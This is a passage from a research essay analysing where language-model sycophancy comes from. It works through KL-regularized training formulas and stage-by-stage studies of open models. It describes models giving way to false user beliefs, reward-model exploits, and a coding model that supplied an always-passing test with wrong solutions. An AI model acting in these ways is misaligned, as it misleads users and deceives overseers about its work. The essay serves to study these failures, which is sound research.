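Even if the copy trained by raters who believe the myth did tell the story about blood more often, it would probably have learned the story from human text, where people have long repeated it. On the combined view, human text determines which exploits a model can easily produce, and training on a flawed reward then selects which of these become common.

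The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out a general version of this view. It uses two factors to predict what an AI system will be like after training: how far a pattern of thinking leads to behaviour that training rewards, and an "implicit prior" covering whatever else made the pattern likely, including imitation of human text. The essay compares combining these factors to Bayesian updating, in which evidence revises a starting belief without replacing it.

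Experiments on mathematical reasoning, which don't involve flattery, support this division. For *Echo Chamber* (2025), researchers trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer data, then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning amplified one style from the mixture and collapsed the others. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports on models that had already learned more than one style of reasoning. Reinforcement learning matched each type of problem to the style that worked best on it, so when one type made up 90 percent of the problems, the matching style appeared in about 90 percent of the answers. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also reports that base models often match their trained successors when researchers draw enough answers from each, which suggests that the base models could already produce the successful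 answers. These studies concern useful behaviour, but the same process should amplify useless behaviour if the reward favours it.

### The formula for an ideally trained model

A short formula makes the view precise. Suppose training could give a model any distribution over answers at all. For each prompt, the best distribution π is the one that maximizes

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

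The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_base), measures how far π has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If every answer the model now gives is twice as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The larger β is, the less this movement costs. The solution is

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

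Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, r(x, y) is the answer's reward, and e is about 2.718. Z is the sum of π_base × e^(βr) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, the trained probability is proportional to the starting probability times e^(βr). At β = 0 the formula returns the starting model. If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β.

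Despite its label, π_base is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the prior in the formula reflects text written by contractors as well as text from the web.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this is the only solution. Taking logarithms of the formula and substituting for r turns the objective into

(1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β)]

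Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The objective therefore has a unique maximum at π = π_β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the formula as a case of Bayes's rule. The starting model is the prior, e^(βr) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, however unlikely it was under the starting model. In this ideal setting, the human prior has a lasting influence only because the penalty holds the model near its starting point. The same mathematics applies to both automatic checks and human approval. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the two differ only in where the reward comes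 from.

### When a behaviour grows

Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g is then the share of answers that are sycophantic. The first theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove gives the change in this share exactly:

(share after training) − (share before) = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov_base is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the rest. Z is always positive, so sycophancy grows if and only if the covariance is positive. Sampling the starting model and scoring its answers gives everything on the right-hand side, so the change in sycophancy can be predicted before training.

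For a yes-or-no feature such as agreement, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the change as

p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of agreeing answers at the start, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among them, and m₀ is the average among all the others. The sign depends on which average is larger. Reward models can score agreement higher when raters' comparisons lean that way, and then m₁ tends to exceed m₀.

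The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Suppose agreement scores 1, correction scores 0 and β is 1. A model that starts out agreeing 30 percent of the time will agree about 54 percent of the time after training, but one that starts at 1 percent will only reach 2.7 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, there is almost nothing for training to amplify.

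This protection depends on the pressure staying moderate. In the same example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, so the model that started at 1 percent would agree half the time at β = 4.6. Greater confidence raises the pressure needed to corrupt an answer, but under the formula no level of confidence makes an answer safe.

### From a human exploit to an alien one

Suppose a user asks why red makes bulls angry. The starting model corrects the myth with probability 0.7 and agrees with it with probability almost exactly 0.3. The remaining one in a billion belongs to a string of gibberish that nobody would write but that happens to hit a flaw in the reward model. Corrections score 0, agreement scores 1 and the gibberish scores 10. The formula then gives these shares:

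| Optimization pressure | Correction | Agreement | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (starting model) | 70% | 30% | 0.0000001% |
| β = 1 | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0.0015% |
| β = 2 | 20.6% | 65.2% | 14.3% |
| β = 3 | 0.007% | 0.06% | 99.94% |

At β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.3 × e, or 0.82, against 0.7 for correction, and the weight of the gibberish is still negligible. At β = 2, the gibberish has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × e²⁰, or 0.49, and at β = 3 its weight is over 10,000. The same starting model and reward therefore produce a human exploit under moderate pressure and an alien one under strong pressure.

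The switch is abrupt because of the penalty for moving so far from the starting model. A model that always produced the gibberish would have a KL divergence of 20.7, the natural logarithm of a billion. At β = 2, the penalty is 10.4 points, slightly more than the 10-point reward for the gibberish. At β = 3, the penalty is only 6.9 points.

Agreement peaks at about 70 percent near β = 1.8 and is already falling at β = 2, before gibberish has replaced it. As pressure increases, a type of answer gains share only while its reward is above the trained model's current average, and even a small share of gibberish raises that average above 1. Someone who measured only sycophancy could mistake the decline for an improvement.

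The result depends heavily on how much the gibberish scores. If it scored 1, the same as agreement, it would stay about 300 million times rarer than agreement at every β, because the formula preserves the starting ratio between equally rewarded answers. Dymetman shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal model approaches the starting model restricted to the answers that pass as pressure grows. An exploit that people commonly use therefore stays far more common than one that nobody would think of. An alien exploit can dominate only if it scores much higher than the human ones.

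A rare answer with a very high score can also be good. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement always scores 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. Weak optimization pressure then increases agreement, while strong pressure reduces it. If the one-in-a-billion answer about bulls were an excellent explanation of how cattle see colour, the same arithmetic would make the model less sycophantic at β = 3.

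One in a billion may be far too high a probability for real gibberish. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of tokens that would score highly with Starling 7B, a public reward model. Their best string scored about 1.9 points above the average for a Llama chat model, but that model gave it a probability of around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. By the formula, β would have to be about 700 for such a string to compete with the model's ordinary answers. Other reward models may have worse flaws, and gibberish does occur under stronger optimization.

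Kwa and colleagues also prove two results about how errors in the reward limit the effect of a KL penalty. If extreme errors are not very rare (heavy-tailed), a model can get an enormous reward while staying close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. If extreme errors are very rare and unrelated to an answer's real quality, relaxing the penalty makes the model more and more useful. Sycophancy doesn't fit the second case because a rater's false belief raises the reward for wrong answers, so the error is related to quality.

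### What training can find

The formula describes the best distribution, but training has to find it by sampling answers. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so saying that an exploit is "in" the model means little. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that the practical question is whether the exploit will turn up in as many samples as developers can afford.

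Best-of-N has a simple limit. If a type of answer has probability p under the starting model, best-of-N chooses it with probability at most N × p, because it can only choose an answer that appears among the N draws. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact probability, which is N times the average of

A × U^(N − 1)

over the starting model's answers. A is 1 for answers of the type in question and 0 for others, and U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than this one. Since U is never more than 1, the average can't exceed p, and the whole expression can't exceed Np.

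In the example about bulls, a million draws would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including the gibberish, and an even chance would take nearly 700 million draws. Best-of-16, by comparison, would choose agreement 99.7 percent of the time. Any practical best-of-N would therefore make this model sycophantic without discovering the gibberish exploit, which has a far higher reward.

Reinforcement learning starts with the same difficulty, since it can't strengthen an answer it never samples. At β = 3 the ideal model produces almost nothing but gibberish, yet a real training run with the same reward might get no further than agreeing with the user. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models probably finish training without some of the reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them, and so they stay closer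 to the pretrained model.

However, reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N over many rounds. Suppose the gibberish contains three odd features, each appearing independently in one answer out of a thousand. If each feature raises the score by itself, training can find the first within a few thousand draws, make it common, and then look for the second in answers that already have the first. If only the full combination raises the score, training still has to find a one-in-a-billion answer by luck. An exploit that looks unreachable from the starting model may therefore be reachable through a series of rewarded steps. The essay on behavioural selection predicts that imitation will matter less as developers optimize harder.

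### Classical gaming as the case with almost no human prior

The combined view explains classical gaming by changing the starting distribution. The agent in CoastRunners was not pretrained on text about boats or races, so its starting distribution can be roughly modelled as uniform, with every sequence of actions equally likely. The starting probability then cancels out of the formula, which leaves the trained probability proportional to e^(βr). According to a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a KL penalty equals a bonus for randomness plus a term that depends on the starting distribution. If that distribution is uniform, the extra term is a constant, so the penalty only encourages the agent to vary its actions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes a penalty towards a uniform distribution,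 which encourages exploration, from one towards a pretrained distribution, which preserves existing behaviour.

This helps explain why classical exploits look so odd. A person playing the game is strongly inclined to head for the finish, so they would make a habit of circling in a lagoon only if it scored far more points. The agent had no such inclination, so circling only had to score more and be easy enough to find. On this view, starting from human demonstrations, as OpenAI suggested, would have increased the optimization pressure needed to make the agent circle, but would not have corrected the scoring that rewarded it.

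People always partly shape the starting distribution in classical gaming, by deciding which controls the agent has, how the simulator works and sometimes which intermediate steps to reward. Random actions also make some outcomes much more likely than others. With four possible actions at each step, any particular sequence of ten has about a one in a million chance, so random steering will hit a nearby target long before it completes a lap. Search therefore limits classical agents too, perhaps more severely than it limits language models. Many of these agents also trained without a KL penalty towards their starting behaviour, so the formula is only an analogy for their training.

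If the analogy is sound, the older evidence shows that optimizing a chatbot will also concentrate on whatever the reward overvalues. It is much weaker evidence about what a chatbot's exploits will look like, or how much optimization pressure it would take to make them strange, because the agent steering the boat had no human habits to overcome.

### How real training departs from the formula

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between setting the wrong training target and failing to reach the right one. The formula describes only the target, and it assumes that training treats every prompt separately and reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the results they derive from it share these assumptions.

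Common training methods don't optimize for exactly this target. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined several ways of adding the KL penalty. The version in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, pushes the model in a direction that is wrong on average, so it doesn't optimize the intended objective. Some of the other versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Dymetman points out that a real network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, and that as the penalty weakens, the network tends to settle on a handful of rewarded answers instead of keeping the starting model's variety. A chatbot might then repeat one flattering formula much more often than people do, even though the formula came from human text.

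Training without a KL penalty lacks the formula's fixed tradeoff between reward and closeness to the starting model, but stopping early can still leave a model near where it began. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. In such cases, the number of training steps partly takes the place of β in limiting how far the model moves.

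Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured how far stepwise training can depart from the ideal. They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, with an automatic checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. The checker rewarded both equally, so the formula implies that wrong answers should have kept their starting share of the accepted answers, about 13 percent. The share fell to 2.5 percent when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. When it was the same for all 64, the share averaged 16 percent, with wide variation between the ten runs.

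The difference arose because one network handled all the problems. When a wrong answer passed on one problem, it became more likely on the others too, and when it failed, it became less likely. A control model with separate parameters for each problem showed almost no such pattern. When the training steps were three times as large, the share of a wrong answer that passed on every problem rose by 60 percentage points instead of 3.

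Raters' errors also differ in how many questions they affect, with a taste for agreement affecting thousands and the myth about bulls only a few. If chatbots behave like the multiplication model, training would tend to strengthen a general habit of agreeing and could even weaken an isolated myth that raters believe. It's uncertain whether this happens in a model millions of times larger, but the possibility is a reason not to expect the formula's exact percentages in practice.

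Strengthening the KL penalty can suppress exploits, but the smaller β in the formula holds back good changes along with bad ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained to write code learned to supply its own test function that always passed. With one prompt, 49.8 percent of its answers combined such a function with an incorrect solution. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy then stayed within 3 points of its level before training.

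The formula can also be made to fit any trained model. If you divide the model's probability for each answer by its starting probability, take the logarithm and divide by β, you get a reward for which that model would be the ideal outcome, even if something else caused its behaviour. To test the combined view, researchers must therefore measure the starting model and the reward separately, then check whether the two together predict what training produces.

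### What the three views predict

The table gives each view in a form definite enough to be wrong, although many of its supporters would add qualifications.

| Question | Sycophancy is ordinary specification gaming | Human text breaks the analogy | Human text supplies the exploit and the reward selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sycophancy present before training on approval? | It may or may not be, but it rises clearly once training rewards approval | Yes, at close to its final rate | Yes, and training then raises it where agreement scores higher |
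| Does the behaviour follow raters' errors? | Yes, and different errors produce different falsehoods | Very little, so copies trained by different raters flatter about equally | Yes, mainly among answers that the starting model already gives fairly often |
| Does training on approval teach models to mislead? | Yes, wherever raters can't check the answer | No, models bluff about as much before this training as after it | Yes, mostly by making familiar ways of persuading people more common |
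| Do exploits stay human in form as optimization grows? | Only while human forms score highest | Yes | At first, until training reaches a stranger exploit that scores much higher |

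## Whether sycophancy is present before training on approval

Researchers disagreed early on about whether base models are sycophantic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues showed models a short biography in which a user states an opinion, then asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. In one example, a language researcher called Alice praises recent progress in text generation and asks whether most research on it is on the wrong track. Large models were much more likely to choose the answer that matched Alice's view. Agreement increased with model size but changed little with the amount of RLHF, and even models with no RLHF agreed with users.

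This was surprising, because it is not obvious why a model that only predicts text would predict that an assistant shares Alice's opinions. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. The answers from davinci matched the user's view 53.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance, and agreement did not increase with model size. Two later models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Changing the scoring method and the last words of the prompt barely altered the results.

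Both results could be right for the models they describe, because people agree with each other on some websites and argue on others, and a prompt can resemble text from either kind. To find out where an assistant's sycophancy comes from, researchers need a copy of the model from the end of each training stage (a checkpoint), and preferably the training data too. Most developers don't release these, but a few open projects do, and several groups used them in 2026.

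### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested every major checkpoint of three open families: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. These are small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Yang and colleagues used three tests:

- SycEval asks factual questions, here 500 in mathematics and 500 in medicine, and then disputes the answers. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
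- The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues. The score is how often the model sides with the user, and 50 percent is neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and for reactions to people's accounts of their conflicts. The score is how often the model soothes the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should question.

The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

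| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
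| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model already scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

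Sycophancy changed differently over training in the three tests, though. On factual questions, the base models gave way most often, and SFT made them do so less. On ELEPHANT, SFT produced the largest increase in sycophancy. When people asked OLMo 3 for advice, the base model validated their feelings in 47 percent of its coherent answers, and the SFT model did so in 84 percent. Human volunteers who answered the same questions did so 19 percent of the time. The base models' figures are unreliable because only 15 to 48 percent of their answers were coherent and addressed the user's situation.

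On the opinion test, it makes sense to subtract the neutral 50 percent before comparing stages. In all three families, the base model then has about half of the final model's excess agreement, roughly 22 points out of 43. This is much more than nostalgebraist found in OpenAI's base models, but later training still adds a lot. The subtraction also lowers the 92 percent figure for Tülu 3's SFT model to 83 percent of the preference-trained model's excess.

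The largest late increase came after preference training had finished. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its last stage, which Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This method rewards answers that pass automatic checks for correctness. It offers no obvious reward for sharing a user's politics, so none of the three views readily explains the increase.

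Averages also obscure some effects of preference training. ELEPHANT includes posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of answers to these posts in which OLMo 3 avoided direct guidance from 66 to 84 percent, but lowered the share in which it accepted the poster's framing from 88 to 71 percent. The summary score excludes both measures, so it does not show how much the kind of sycophancy changed.

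### Tracing sycophancy to the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's internal activity during agreeing and disagreeing answers, and treated the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 noticeably more sycophantic in open conversation, but had only a small effect on OLMo 3. Training examples from SFT and preference training activated the direction about equally on average. Since the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, Yang and colleagues suggest that SFT exposed them to more sycophancy.

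This evidence is weaker than the test scores. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of arithmetic word problems, including one about a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighing his cattle. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly respond to those. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because SFT trains a model to imitate an answer, while a preference pair trains it on the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones, which suggests that preference training did push models towards it.

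A model can also represent sycophancy long before it behaves sycophantically. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for character traits formed within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo 3's training on text and could still steer the finished assistant. This fits the idea that assistants reuse characters learned from human text, but it doesn't show how often the base model acts on such a trait.

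### Push and firmness

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have been treating two behaviours as one. A model may follow a claim that appears in the prompt alongside the question, or it may drop an answer it has given when the user objects. Yao and colleagues measured both behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five model families: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

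They used multiple-choice questions, so they could read the probability of each answer directly from the model. Each question appeared once by itself and again after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Two quantities describe what happened:

firmness = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), without the suggestion

push = firmness − the same difference with the suggestion in the prompt

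Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested wrong answer 0.2. Its firmness is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1, so a push of 1.5 makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one. Another model gives the two answers 0.95 and 0.01. Its firmness is 4.6, and after the same push it still favours the right answer by about 21 to 1. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but a researcher who counted only changed answers would call the second one resistant.

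Later training made the models much firmer in their answers. It increased the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. A firmer model is also harder to correct, because it holds to its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt. A professor who specialized in the topic had more influence than a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on each of four sets of questions, and the base models and their released descendants agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. The ranking of sources therefore existed before any training as an assistant.

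However, much of this push had nothing to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which does not endorse B, produced between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the professor's or user's statement produced only about one unit more push than that sentence, enough to multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. Later training raised this difference to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 models.

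Following a professor isn't necessarily sycophantic either, since experts are usually right. The smaller models tended to give more weight to a user who insisted on an answer than to a professor who stated one, which is harder to defend. In larger base models, this difference shrank or reversed. Some apparent deference to users may therefore be a crude use of evidence that improves with scale.

The results changed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. They dropped at most 20 percent of correct answers at any level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5's least firm ones. The released assistants dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. At the same level of firmness, every tuned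 model dropped answers more often than its base model did.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. The tuned models switched to the suggested answer in 61 to 100 percent of cases when the sentence "I think the answer is B" came as a reply, against 12 to 52 percent when it came before the question. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at each stage after base training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a less firm one. Qwen2.5's released model did behave that way, keeping about three quarters of its firmest answers, so training a model to be an assistant doesn't inevitably make it compliant in this sense.

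### Why the same base model looks both stubborn and pliable

Yang and colleagues found that base models gave in more often than tuned ones when challenged, while Yao and colleagues found the opposite. Both groups tested the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, but on quite different tasks. The model dropped its correct answers after 59 percent of rebuttals in one study and at most 20 percent of the time in the other.

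The wording of the user's objection probably accounts for much of the difference between Yao's and Yang's results. The bare objection in Yao's test doesn't give the model another answer to adopt, while Yang's rebuttals always name a wrong one. The mildest rebuttal only states the wrong answer, and the others add a claim of expertise, an invented explanation or an invented journal article. When Yao and colleagues also named an alternative, the Llama base model switched on about half of the questions, which is close to Yang's 59 percent. It did so however firm its first answer was.

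Half of Yang's rebuttals appear before the question in a fresh prompt, as a note giving the supposed answer, so they don't reply to anything. Yao and colleagues would count these notes as claims in the prompt, which influence every base model. Yang's overall score combines them with real replies.

Base models aren't trained for conversation, so Yang and colleagues wrote one out as plain text and ended the prompt, after the user's rebuttal, with "Revised Answer:". A model that predicts text may well follow that label with a different answer, because people rarely write it above an answer they haven't changed. Yao's pushback test used the chat format of each base model's tuned version and had no such label.

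Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and asked another AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge the answers. A base model would count as sycophantic if it made an arithmetic mistake on its second attempt, even one unrelated to the rebuttal. Yang's protocol has only rebuttals, so it doesn't show how often this happened. A neutral request to answer again, which Yao and colleagues include among their prompts, would have shown this.

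Yang and colleagues cut off text where a model began inventing new questions, and sent no rebuttal when the first answer was a refusal or off topic. Each checkpoint's score covers only the questions it answered correctly, with no adjustment for how firm those answers were. Yao and colleagues compared equally firm answers but counted a reply only if the model still chose a letter, which excluded the OLMo 2 base model from the pushback test. Their low rates therefore describe base models that can already stay in the role of an assistant for two turns.

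The wording may not explain everything. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested were also less resistant on one set of questions that offered only two options. It's safer to conclude that tuning makes this behaviour more common than to conclude that base models lack it.

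That is still a problem for the view that sycophancy is mainly copied from human writing. If it were, the base model should give way to an objection about as often as the assistant does. The third view fits these results better because it requires only a low starting rate for training to increase.

### When models start to give way

Two other studies place the main increase at different stages. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. In four families, the base model switched to the wrong answer 0.2 to 4 percent as many times as the tuned model. Llama 3.1 switched 11 times before tuning and about 5,950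 times after. The OLMo 2 base model switched on 5.3 percent of the questions it could answer correctly, and this rose to 57.7 percent after SFT.

Gupta and colleagues found that base models changed their answers far less often than tuned models, whereas Yao and colleagues found that they changed them more often when a claim came before the question. Firmness can't explain the conflict, because Yao's base models were also less firm than the tuned ones. The conflict may arise partly because only one of Gupta's seven cues was a plain suggestion from a user. That cue was also the only one to leave a clear trace in the base models' internal activity, which agrees with Yao's finding that base models register such claims. Most of Gupta's comparisons also use raw counts, so a base model that answered few questions correctly in their format had few chances to switch. In OLMo 2, where they also report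 rates, the difference was still more than tenfold.

Qwen2.5 was the exception among the five, because its base model followed the cues more often than its tuned model did, with 5,580 switches against about 3,680. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter the base model's training text and to write some of it. They couldn't test whether this caused the difference, but it means that a "base model" may already be influenced by earlier assistants.

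Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophancy increased most during preference training. They asked OLMo 3 a thousand questions that all their models could answer correctly, and challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" and a claim that a textbook gave a different answer. The model gave up 12 percent of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32 percent after preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO). The rate stayed about the same through the final training stage.

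Yang and colleagues tested the same two stages of OLMo 3 and found that sycophancy rose by only 3.3 points. Their rebuttals supplied a wrong answer, and the SFT model already gave way to 60.5 percent of them. Blank's main challenges didn't supply one, and every model became more sycophantic when Blank and colleagues tried additional challenges that did. Stronger challenges can therefore hide an increase that shows up with milder ones. On Blank's test, the SFT model's score was less than 40 percent of the preference-trained model's, so Yang's minimum of 92 percent holds only for the tests Yang and colleagues chose.

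The results for Tülu 3 are more consistent. All three groups that followed it through preference training found that it gave way to pushback somewhat less afterwards. But Yao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 gave way more after every stage. Both are open models of similar size and both use DPO, so you can't predict the effect on sycophancy from the training method alone, and the data matter more.

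### How neutral preference data made OLMo 3 give way

For about half of the answer pairs in OLMo 3's DPO data, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answers and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected answers. The trained model is meant to learn from the difference in quality. However, the larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on Blank's test.

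Blank and colleagues trained new models to check whether this difference caused the increase. A model trained only on these pairs gave way 35 percent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's. This is strong evidence that the difference caused the increase, because the prompts stayed the same while the teachers changed.

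The preference pairs did not appear to reward sycophancy. Only 4 percent of the preference dataset had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the assistant wrongly giving way. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, the developers' method preferred that answer only 10.6 percent of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

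This complicates the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, by which sycophancy grows when agreeing answers score higher, because agreeing answers apparently didn't score higher on the training prompts. But DPO implicitly learns a reward from the pairs, and the reward that best fits these labels is how much more likely the large teacher is than the small one to write a given answer. The large teacher gives in to pushback far more often, so this reward would also favour giving in. The student could learn to resemble the large model in general and pick up its sycophancy along with its better answers.

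When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model only to copy the preferred answers from OLMo 3's whole preference dataset, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO. Six other methods that compare preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO. Comparing answers strengthened a trait that one teacher already had, much as the third view would predict, but the flaw in the reward was not a human preference for agreement.

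### Whether human preferences are to blame

Yang and colleagues infer that human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than developers' choices of training data. They reason that if most sycophancy is present after SFT, people's ratings can't have caused it. This is reasonable only if earlier ratings didn't influence SFT and preference training used people's ratings.

The SFT data don't meet the first condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other AI models wrote a sizable part of the data, and that these models had gone through preference training. Several of SmolLM3's SFT datasets, for instance, name Qwen3-32B, the sycophantic teacher in Blank's experiments. Older models could therefore have passed sycophancy on to their successors, as Forethought describes, in which case the ratings used to train the older models would still be part of the cause.

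Yang and colleagues tried to check this with pairs of human-written Reddit replies, in which users had preferred one reply to the other. The preferred replies activated the sycophancy direction slightly more, but only in about 52 percent of pairs, and both kinds scored well below the models' training data. This suggests that these preferences favour sycophancy only weakly. But votes on a public forum aren't ratings from the person a reply flatters, and the check depends on the same questionable direction.

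The preference data don't meet the second condition either. Most of OLMo 3's pairs that didn't come from the two Qwen models came from a pool of 23 models, and GPT-4.1 chose the winners. Tülu 3's developers also used a GPT model as the judge. SmolLM3's preference data include Tülu 3's collection and a second version whose name suggests it came from the same two Qwen models. As far as these descriptions show, no human rater chose the winning answers for any of the three families, so Yang's comparison does not directly test training on human approval.

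AI judges aren't wholly independent of people, since their developers also trained them on human preferences. A judge might have learned raters' liking for agreement, or learned to penalize agreement more consistently than raters do. The stage-by-stage scores can't distinguish these possibilities. Yang's evidence shows that some widely used preference datasets add little sycophancy, but it does not rule out that human ratings encouraged sycophancy in the models that wrote and judged those data.

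SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had relatively little preference training, each making one pass over 169,000 to 273,000 preference pairs with DPO or a close relative. These methods train on a fixed collection of answers, whereas large-scale RLHF repeatedly samples new answers and strengthens those that score well, so it is more likely to reinforce whatever its reward overvalues. A small increase under DPO is therefore weak evidence of how much a company's longer training against human approval might raise sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but their reported results for those sizes cover only claims in the prompt and compare only the base and released versions.

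Perez and colleagues did vary the amount of RLHF, and they found that agreement with users' opinions hardly depended on it. This supports Yang's conclusion for one company's models and for matters of opinion, which often have no right answer. It is weaker evidence about whether models drop a correct answer when a user objects, the behaviour that later training seems to strengthen most.

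## Whether the behaviour follows the errors of raters

If sycophancy is an exploit that the reward favours, it should rise where raters prefer agreement and fall where they prefer correction. Comparing the training stages of open models couldn't test this, because AI judges or fixed rules, not people, apparently chose the winning answers in those models' preference data. Other researchers have examined people's ratings, measured what reward models learned from them, and changed the reward to see whether the behaviour changed.

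### What raters prefer

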